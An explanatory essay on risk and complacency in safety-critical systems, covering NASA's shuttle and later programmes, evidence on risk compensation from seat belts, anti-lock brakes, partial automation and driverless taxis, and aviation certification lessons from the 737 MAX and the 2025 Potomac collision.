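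The sociologist William Freudenburg argued that risk analysts should include this loss of caution in their calculations. He thought this mattered most where the expected probability of failure is low and an organisation manages the hazard for a long time, because complacency then has time to set in. A technician who inspects a part a thousand times without finding a fault has little reason to expect one the next day. Staff also get less practice in noticing failures when failures are rare, and managers looking for savings will notice that the inspections never find anything. An analyst who assumes that people will stay as careful as they were in the first year will therefore underestimate the risk.

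NASA's history fits this argument. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that Apollo's extensive safety programme, with its overlapping checks, had become ineffective by 1986. Johnson (2012) wrote in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* that accidents and periods of success had caused large swings in safety funding. Safety budgets depend on many things besides vigilance, but cutting them because flights have gone well is a form of complacency.

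### Treating near misses as warnings

The loss of caution is not inevitable. Feynman found the opposite attitude in the group that checked the Shuttle's flight software, while others at NASA were accepting burned seals. One team wrote the programs, and a separate team looked for faults in them as a suspicious customer would. Both teams took any error found in testing very seriously and studied its origin to avoid repeating it, although it had endangered nobody. Managers had still suggested cutting these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme.

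Orr, who had worked on the software, describes a timing error that engineers found hours before a launch in August 1984. It might have stopped the booster separation commands from working. The engineers expected the hardware to cope, but they tested it anyway and it failed. NASA delayed the flight by two days and corrected the program. Yet when Challenger flew, the software still contained more than 300 errors that would be found over the next 25 years. A few could have killed a crew in rare circumstances. Vigilance made the software much safer but did not justify assuming that it was free of faults.

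NASA tried to make such vigilance permanent after Columbia. In 2004 it gave safety specialists a formal role in decisions about risk and a clearer way to appeal if managers overruled them. Johnson judged the change effective, though he was reporting on his own organisation. The first flight after the accident, in July 2005, shed another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. This time NASA stopped flying for almost a year and removed the part of the tank that had shed the foam. According to Hamlin and colleagues, better foam, inspection and repair in orbit, and plans to rescue a stranded crew cut the estimated risk from debris by about 70 per cent. All 22 flights after the loss of Columbia returned safely. With a risk of one in 85 per flight, the chance of that was 77 per cent, and it would not have been surprising at the earlier level of risk either.

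NASA also became more open about the numbers. For the private capsules that now carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it set a limit of one in 270 on the chance of losing a crew during a mission. Before SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020, its estimated risk was one in 276. That risk is not negligible, and confirming the estimate from the flight record would take about 800 flights without a loss.

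Boeing's Starliner capsule tested whether the reforms had lasted. Several of its thrusters failed as it brought two astronauts to the station in June 2024. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home, but NASA was not satisfied and returned it empty that September. It landed safely, which under the reasoning of 1985 would have counted as evidence that the managers had been too cautious. In February 2026 NASA instead classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test in 2022, and NASA had launched a crew without fully explaining those failures. The reforms did not prevent that decision, although they worked once the astronauts were in orbit.

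The heat shield for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, raised the same question. On an uncrewed flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's shield lost charred material in more than 100 places, which engineers had not predicted. After investigating for about two years, NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material. It decided to keep the same design for the first crewed flight but change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Critics, including a former shuttle astronaut, said NASA was again choosing to fly with damage that the design did not allow for. NASA had a better case for flying than in 1985, because its engineers had reproduced the damage in ground tests and changed the flight to avoid the cause. One safe return cannot show which side was right, because the crew would probably come home even if the critics were correct.

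## Seat belts, brakes and driver assistance: do protected people take more risk?

The Shuttle flew only 135 times, too few to measure how much danger NASA's loss of caution added. There is far more evidence from roads. About 40,000 people a year died in American traffic in the 1980s and 1990s, and the states passed safety laws at different times. Researchers can therefore compare states with and without a law to estimate how much of a device's protection drivers offset by driving less carefully.

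The American government began requiring seat belts and other safety devices in new cars in the 1960s. By 1975, engineering studies implied that a fifth more people would have died on the roads each year without these devices. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths. He reasoned that some buyers would have chosen safer cars anyway, and that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down. His figures pointed to fewer deaths inside cars, but more deaths among pedestrians and more non-fatal accidents. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a longer study for a Washington think tank, he claimed only "some increase in driver risk-taking".

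Critics reworked Peltzman's model to account for motorcycles and found that regulation had saved lives, with no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the safety devices' engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people keep their risk at a target level, much as a thermostat keeps a temperature. On this theory, a driver whose car becomes safer goes faster or pays less attention until the risk is back at the target, and only measures that change how much risk people will accept can lower the accident rate for long. The idea predates Wilde. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a prediction from about half a century earlier that better brakes would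 not make driving safer, because drivers would learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same relative margin.

Peltzman's reasoning allows any amount of offset, depending on how much drivers value speed and convenience. Wilde's is easier to test because it requires a full offset.

### How much extra risk cancels a device

Suppose a device cuts the harm from each risky act, such as overtaking on a bend, by a share r. Drivers would then have to commit 1/(1 − r) times as many risky acts for the total harm to stay the same. A seat belt cuts the harm by about 45 per cent, so they would have to commit 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as many.

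| Cut in harm per risky act | Increase in risky acts that cancels it | Net effect if risky acts rise by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 8% more harm |
| 45% | 1.8 times | 34% less harm |
| 90% | 10 times | 88% less harm |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 99.88% less harm |

A modest increase in risk-taking can cancel the benefit of a weak safety device but barely reduces the benefit of a strong one. If a device cuts risk a thousandfold, people would have to take a thousand times as many risks to cancel its benefit, and they don't have enough time to do that.

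In the formula, r is fixed. That is reasonable for a seat belt, which works whether or not the driver is paying attention, but not for a barrier that somebody must watch or maintain, because neglect weakens it.

A seat belt does not protect pedestrians, who bear the full effect of any extra risk the driver takes. In a hypothetical country with roughly American proportions, 35,000 unbelted car occupants and 5,000 other people die on the roads each year. If everybody in a car puts on a belt and drivers then take 20 per cent more risks, occupants' deaths fall to 23,100 and other deaths rise to 6,000. Total deaths fall by nearly 11,000, but 1,000 more people die who got no benefit from the belts. If drivers took 65 per cent more risks, total deaths would return to 40,000, although fewer occupants would still die than before they wore belts.

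### Seat belts

Seat belts can affect deaths outside the car only by changing how people drive, so those deaths can be used to test for compensation. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), applied this test to the 50 American states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997, when all of them except New Hampshire adopted a belt law.

People are more likely to wear seat belts where driving is dangerous. This may explain why states with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, a pattern that seemed to support Peltzman. Cohen and Einav therefore isolated the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. A law that let police stop a car because of an unfastened belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while a law that let them issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else raised it by about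 11.

With this correction, greater belt use clearly reduced deaths among car occupants but did not significantly change deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This does not rule out some compensation by drivers. In the logarithmic version of their model, the 95 per cent range for the effect of raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent runs from about 8 per cent fewer deaths outside the car to about 6 per cent more. The linear version gives a less precise estimate.

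Cohen and Einav estimated that the same increase in belt use would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. The government expected 5,536, close to the number that would be saved if belts prevented 45 per cent of deaths and nobody drove differently. Riskier driving could account for some of the shortfall. Another likely cause is that cautious people obey belt laws more readily, and belts save fewer lives among people who seldom crash.

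Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved to the stricter kind of law. They found that stricter laws cut occupants' deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Most versions of their model showed no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of the four versions showed more deaths outside cars after a state switched from the weaker law to the stricter one. This is some evidence that deaths outside cars partly offset the lives saved inside them, though it depends on the choice of model. None of the versions they report suggests that belts failed to protect their wearers.

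### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They had done well on test tracks, and few cars had them in the 1980s, which made them a good test of Wilde's theory. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe the prediction that drivers would cancel out the whole benefit by driving less cautiously. They studied the brakes in ordinary German traffic, including a Munich taxi fleet in which only some cars had them.

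The taxi drivers took more risks in the cars with anti-lock brakes, and the collision rates of the two groups did not differ significantly, according to a summary on AutoSpies, a site for car enthusiasts. Supporters of risk homeostasis have cited the trial ever since. But by Wilde's own account the fleet had only 747 accidents over three years. Even if the two groups had driven equally far and faced the same risk, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 14 per cent either way. The trial was big enough to rule out a large benefit, but too small to show whether the extra risk-taking cancelled the brakes' benefit or left a modest gain.

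Taxi drivers also earn more by completing trips quickly, so they have an unusually strong reason to trade safety for speed. Racing drivers, whose job is to drive as fast as the car allows, have an even stronger one. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, an analysis of Formula One, found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This is one of the few known cases in which riskier driving fully offset the benefit of safety measures.

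The best evidence on anti-lock brakes for ordinary drivers comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, found that the brakes cut involvement in non-fatal crashes by 6 per cent in cars and 8 per cent in light trucks, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009) points out that earlier government studies had found more deaths in cars with anti-lock brakes.

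The near-zero result came from two large effects that offset each other. Cars with anti-lock brakes hit fewer pedestrians and had fewer collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but they ran off the road more often. Risk compensation does not fit this pattern well. If drivers had simply become more reckless, they should have hit more pedestrians too. When a driver swerves in panic, a car with locked wheels slides straight on, while a car with anti-lock brakes follows the steering, possibly into a ditch. This could explain the increase in cars running off the road without any change in how much risk drivers meant to take.

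Studies that observed drivers directly also found little compensation. NHTSA lent people six instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. A roadside study for NHTSA found slightly higher speeds in cars with the brakes, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A month may be too short for habits to change, and these drivers had less to gain from speed than the Munich taxi drivers did.

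The British transport research laboratory TRL found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. Its researchers suggested that these drivers were not getting the benefit of the system, perhaps because they could not press the pedal as hard as younger men. An accident rate alone cannot show whether a device fails to reduce accidents because people use it badly or because it makes them overconfident.

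Anti-lock brakes could also shift harm to others without making anyone reckless. In crash data from five American states, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32 per cent less likely to hit the car in front on a wet road, but about 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner leaves the driver behind less room to stop. But Matthes (2013) found in German accident data that anti-lock brakes and stability control reduced the damage in crashes that other drivers caused. The effect on other people can therefore be harmful or beneficial, and Peltzman considered only harmful effects.

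Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to bring a skidding car back into line. When NHTSA decided in 2007 to require it, the agency estimated that it would prevent 34 per cent of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59 per cent in sport utility vehicles. These estimates came mainly from comparing crashes of cars with and without the system, so they already included the effect of any extra risks drivers took because they had it. Drivers also seldom notice stability control until they skid, so they have little reason to rely on it. But seat belts kept their benefit too, even though everybody notices them, so whether drivers notice a safety measure may not be decisive.

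### Drivers who supervise a machine

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Its protection depends on the driver's attention, yet it gives the driver less reason to stay attentive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied drivers using such systems for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were much more likely to check a phone or eat than when they drove without it. Some were distracted from the start, and others became more distracted as they got used to the system. According to Malay Mail (2024), the 29 volunteers were distracted for 30 per cent of the time.

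In a parallel study of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers learned the timing of the reminders to pay attention. They responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which kept the warnings from escalating but does not show that they were watching the road. The reminders were a safety measure against complacency, and some drivers learned to satisfy them without becoming more attentive.

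Drivers often trust these systems to do more than the makers claim. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports this from a survey of frequent users of three systems, from General Motors, Tesla and Nissan. Some systems let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in a worrying situation. People do not always act as they say they would, but this suggests that sharing the steering keeps drivers more involved than asking them only to watch.

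Less attentive drivers do not necessarily crash more with partial automation, because the car may brake or steer in time when they fail to. The crash evidence is poor. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot had apparently played a part. We cannot work out Autopilot's net effect from that number without knowing how many crashes it prevented. The same year, insurers' researchers found no convincing evidence in records for Nissan and BMW cars that partial automation prevented crashes. Tesla reports far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than the American average, but drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer with or without it.

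I think this probably means that much of the expected benefit of partial automation is lost. It doesn't show that partial automation has made driving more dangerous overall, because nobody has published crash rates for similar cars and roads that could settle the question.

### Taxis without drivers

A driverless taxi removes the need for an attentive driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest public record. It reports its mileage voluntarily, but other American operators do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

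IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a comparison of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, up to 2024, with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer that caused injury. Their rate of reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

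These results depend on several judgements by the insurers' researchers. During the years they studied, companies had to report even minor incidents involving automated cars, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent of them. A different rule for deciding which crashes a driver would report would have changed the 68 per cent figure, though probably not enough to reverse the result.

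Waymo has more recent figures of its own, covering 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, per million miles | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Serious injury or death, per million miles | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Injury to a pedestrian, total | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist, total | 65 | 9 |

Waymo raised the human rate in the first row on the assumption that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo paid for this analysis and has an interest in the outcome, but it publishes the data and methods. The insurers' study used different methods and found an advantage of similar size. Pedestrians and cyclists gained at least as much as people in cars, the opposite of what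 Peltzman saw in his figures.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing Waymo with the human average may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works, because that average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from how people drive now. For the question of complacency, distracted drivers belong in the comparison, because distraction is one of the risks a driverless car removes. The objection about old cars is stronger. Waymo's vehicles also have more sensors than an ordinary car and operate in areas the company has chosen, so their record does not isolate the effect of removing the driver.

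Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the worst accidents. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and roughly 40,000 people die, which is equivalent to three or four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. That is too few to show whether Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is lower. Its roughly 4,000 cars also share software, so one bad update could affect many of them on the same day. Years of separate minor crashes would not reveal the risk of such a common-cause failure. Passengers don't have to stay alert, but the people who test the software can still become complacent, as the Shuttle's managers did.

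Complacency usually makes individual users lose some of their protection, but not all of it. Seat belts and stability control kept most or much of their benefit. Anti-lock brakes lost theirs in fatal crashes, probably more because of steering than recklessness. If a builder claims a risk of one in a million and users take twice as many chances, the risk is still only one in 500,000. But the claim is much weaker if the calculation counts an alert human as one of the barriers, because the better the automation works, the less practice that person gets at stepping in.

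## Airliners: where safety measures have worked best

The safety record of airlines is the best evidence that precautions can make a risk very small. Airlines make more than 35 million flights a year, enough to measure a very low rate of fatal accidents, while Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show their rate of fatal crashes. Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the average for 2021 to 2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. Someone who took one flight a day would have a 50% chance of being on a flight with a fatal accident within about 54 years at the 1959 rate, and within about 10,600 years at the recent rate.

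Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. Each rate below is the last ten-year average it gives for that generation.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
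| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire: computers carry the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

The first-generation figure dates from around 1980, so the sixtyfold fall also reflects better training, regulation and air traffic control. The third and fourth generations both fly today, and the newer one's accident rate is still less than a third of the older one's. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its aircraft made 79 per cent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025.

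The fatal accident rate for a single year depends on which aircraft and accidents are included. Airbus counted three fatal accidents among jets in 2025, or one per 11.7 million flights. IATA, which includes propeller aircraft, counted eight, or about one per 4.8 million. Airbus and Boeing both left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not established its cause. Including it would raise Airbus's rate to one per 8.8 million. All these rates are well below one per million flights.

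Rare extreme accidents also matter less here than in nuclear power. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* attributes most of that year's 394 deaths to two crashes, so one or two accidents can dominate a year. They do not dominate the whole record. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents since 1959, with about 30,400 deaths on board. The worst, a collision between two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, or less than 2 per cent of that total. In nuclear power, by contrast, Fukushima alone made up more than half of the recorded cost. An airliner holds a few hundred people, and that limits the harm even if its designers have made a mistake. (Boeing's count excludes deliberate attacks. Those of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them on the ground.)

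### Where one in a billion came from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Engineers rank each possible failure by its effect. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work noticeably harder, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one no more than about once in ten million. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft, is once in a billion flight hours.

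Regulators reached this last figure by working backwards from the accident record. Large jets had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. For convenience, they assumed without counting that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the allowance.

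Airliners have done better than this target required. By Boeing's figures, an average flight lasts about 2.4 hours, so aircraft that just met the target would have about 0.24 system-caused accidents per million flights. Airbus's rate for 2025 was lower, at 0.09 per million flights, even though it includes accidents from every operational cause.

Engineers try to meet the target mainly through redundancy, and they calculate its effect by multiplying failure rates, as reactor analysts do. If three independent channels can each control the rudder, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the figure for one channel, which a laboratory can do in about four months. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems.

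As in a reactor, a shared cause can disable the backups. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that birds fly in flocks, so bird strikes on a plane's two engines are not independent. In January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an Airbus over New York, and its crew landed it on the Hudson River. The FAA tests engines by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, but experts still disagree about how many birds to use, which kinds and at what speed.

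Software is a harder problem because three copies of the same program will all make the same mistake when given the same input, so engineers cannot multiply their failure rates. Instead, an industry standard called DO-178C prescribes how to write and check the code. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Independent staff must repeat many of the checks. This work does not produce a failure rate, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) note in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that for complex designs the rules allow thorough work in place of statistics.

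### Why no test can confirm the target

Engineers relying on testing alone would need three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). With 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would take 34 years, and any significant change to the design would mean starting again.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that this made it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software. They also considered having separate teams each write a version of a program, so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. That helps only if the versions fail independently, and confirming their independence at such low failure rates would again take far too much testing.

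Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how much confidence a period without failures justifies. If engineers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat all values as equally plausible, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. It would have to run for about a billion hours without failing before its chance of failing in the next hour fell to one in a billion.

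Engineers rarely start with no idea, of course. They have studied the design, fixed the faults they found and flown similar aircraft. Bishop and colleagues show how far such knowledge can help. If assessors are confident to degree p that the chance of an accident on each flight is no more than a claimed value q, and are sure that it is at most Q even if the claim is wrong, then the chance of an accident on the next flight is at most:

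p × q + (1 − p) × Q

Suppose assessors claim a risk of one in a billion, are 99 per cent confident in that claim, and put the worst-case risk at one in 1,000 if they are wrong. The formula then gives a risk of about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the assessors are wrong. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a trillion would barely change the result unless they also became more confident in the claim.

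Accident-free flights reduce this doubt gradually. In another of their examples, assessors are 80 per cent confident in a claimed accident risk of one in 100,000 per flight. They need about 1,000 flights without an accident to bring the worst-case risk on the next flight down to one in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed risk.

Suppose assessors are 80 per cent confident that an aircraft's risk of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per flight. If they are wrong, the true risk could be anything above that. A very high risk would probably have caused an accident already, while a risk only slightly above the claim would do little harm. The worst case after 1,000 safe flights is in between, at roughly one in 900. An aircraft that dangerous would have a 33 per cent chance of completing 1,000 flights safely, against 99 per cent for one that meets the claim. By Bayes' rule, the assessors'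 doubt falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. The overall risk per flight is then 8 per cent of one in 900 plus 92 per cent of one in 100,000, or about one in 10,000. If the assessors had claimed a risk of one in a billion with the same confidence, the result would have been hardly any better, at about one in 12,000.

The real risk may be much lower than these upper limits. Bishop and colleagues think that when safety claims are wrong, they usually do not seem to be very dangerously wrong. The starting confidence is also a judgement, so they want companies and regulators to study how often past claims failed, and how badly. But the example shows why airlines can resolve doubts that other industries cannot. Airlines build up experience quickly, since fifty airliners making four flights a day complete 1,000 flights in five days.

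### Learning from crashes

Downer goes further and argues that aviation's good record does not really come from calculation. If engineers cannot verify a one-in-a-billion failure rate by tests or models, they should not be able to predict it or design for it, yet airliners perform about as well as predicted. His explanation is that, in practice, the FAA looks at how earlier aircraft performed, checks that the changes in a new one will not make it worse, and expects a similar record.

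Safety measures work well for airliners because designs change slowly. Manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to adopt fly-by-wire controls and lightweight composite materials, but waited until air forces had used both for decades. Similar aircraft therefore fly enough hours for rare faults to appear, and investigators will search the ocean floor for years to find the cause of a crash. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators traced the failures to stress at the corners of their square-cut windows, which pressure tests had not revealed. Later airliners have rounded windows, but such a specific lesson is useful only while new aircraft resemble earlier ones.

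Downer's counter-example is Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing, new alloys and unusual landing gear. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, with one fatal crash, in July 2000. This rate is much worse than that of ordinary jets, though a single accident is weak evidence. If Concorde had been as safe as second-generation jets, the chance of at least one fatal accident in 50,000 flights would have been about 5 per cent. Concorde's perfect record before the crash was equally weak evidence that it was safe.

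Downer also reports objections to his view. The historians Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant point out that engineers aim to build things that work, and that most of what they build does work, regardless of what philosophers think of the tests. Downer replies that a small error in a test hardly matters for most machines, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours allows no such error. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer takes this as a sign of how conservative the engineers are. That answer makes his theory hard to test, because any innovation that succeeds can be called modest.

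He may also overstate what flying experience can prove. By Boeing's count, commercial jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959. Even if a particular failure had never happened in that time, the 3/n rule would not justify claiming a rate below one in 650 million hours. The record is enough to confirm that whole aircraft are very safe, but not that each of 100 possible failures meets the target. For those, regulators still depend on analysis, and nobody can count the crashes that analysts have prevented by removing dangerous faults from designs.

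Still, Downer is probably right that the industry could not have reached today's accident rate through calculation alone. Airlines also learned from hundreds of crashes that killed passengers and crews, which is discouraging for a technology whose first serious accident could kill thousands of people. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide comparable experience. Downer wants governments to plan for large reactor accidents, with wider evacuation plans and fewer reactors on each site.

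Other industries can copy some of aviation's methods without its casualties. They can introduce a new design in small numbers, as Bishop and colleagues recommend, and keep it stable while evidence accumulates. They can also investigate near misses as if they were accidents. Near misses are much more common than accidents and kill nobody, so they are the best objection to the idea that safety has to be learned from disasters, though they only improve safety if somebody acts on them.

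### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing has revised it several times. For the MAX, which entered service in 2017, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward. These engines tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. The MAX had two vanes on its fuselage that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight.

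Boeing's engineers rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it, if necessary by switching off the motor that moved the tail. That rating allowed the design to rely on a single vane. In 2019 American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty vane would set off. The rating therefore treated the pilots as a safeguard, but the fault that triggered MCAS also distracted them.

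On 29 October 2018, a faulty vane caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the motor. The aircraft then went back into service.

The Lion Air crash was strong evidence that the safety assessment was wrong. Suppose the MAX fleet had flown a million hours by then. If failures of this kind destroyed one aircraft per billion hours, the chance of losing one so soon would have been about one in 1,000. At one per million hours, the chance would have been 63 per cent. Someone who had been 99 per cent confident in the lower rate, with the higher rate as the only alternative, should have been about 14 per cent confident in it after one crash.

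The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In an analysis that December, the agency predicted more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't fixed. Officials judged that the reminder would keep the risk acceptable during the months Boeing needed to finish the software. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

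Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the grounding in the United States lasted until November 2020. The revised software compares both vanes and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's summary lists no other fatal loss of a MAX up to the end of 2025. Because of the two crashes, the MAX still has a rate of 0.27 fatal losses per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s.

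Defenders of certification can fairly say that the rules were adequate, because if Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single points of failure would have required a second sensor. Boeing made its mistake in reasoning about the rating, and more precise failure rates for the vanes would not have corrected it. The case also complicates Downer's account, because the MAX was a cautious update of one of the most familiar aircraft in the world, and its resemblance to earlier 737s made a dangerous change look routine.

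### The collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

A helicopter route crossed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. In its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board named the route's placement as part of the probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to review the route or act on warnings. Several barriers should still have kept the two aircraft apart.

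| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| A height limit for helicopters | The crew flew above it, because the Army had not made sure pilots understood how far their altimeters could be wrong |
| The helicopter crew's own lookout | The instructor reported the jet in sight without positively identifying it |
| The controller | One person was handling both helicopters and airliners, and a helicopter pilot's brief radio transmission blocked the instruction to pass behind the jet |
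| The jet's collision warning system | It gave a general alert, but at such a low height it did not tell pilots how to avoid a collision |

These barriers were not independent. Darkness and city lights made it hard for both crews to see each other, and heavy traffic overloaded the controller who should have helped them. The NTSB described a "gradual normalization" of relying on pilots to see and avoid each other, much as NASA had come to accept damaged seals.

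Six weeks after the accident, the NTSB announced that it had already counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024, among 944,179 commercial operations at the airport, according to the public radio station KBIA (2025). In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, an average of one every two weeks.

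The larger number should be read with some caution because, as Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, early and later estimates had conflicted. One system recorded 390 encounters a month within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That rate would produce almost exactly the total first announced, but many of those encounters may have been routine. Another system, covering January 2018 to February 2025, recorded about 66 encounters a month within 1,000 feet and between five and six within 500 feet.

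Judging by the second set of figures, procedures and alert pilots were probably keeping most of the aircraft apart. If aircraft had passed one another at random, halving the distance would have cut the number of encounters to about a quarter, but the number fell to about a twelfth. Over those seven years, about 480 pairs still came within 500 feet of each other. Nearly half the helicopters on the route also exceeded its height limits at least once.

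These near misses were much more informative than the absence of a collision. By the 3/n rule, 944,179 operations without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in 315,000, far worse than the normal rate of fatal airline accidents. The near misses could have revealed the danger before anyone died, but few people were looking at them. Price found that before the accident, nobody used some of the tracking systems to monitor close encounters, and helicopter operators did not know when they had triggered an airliner's collision warning. Pilots and controllers had filed more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport, and the FAA had not adopted a local working group's proposals to make the route safer.

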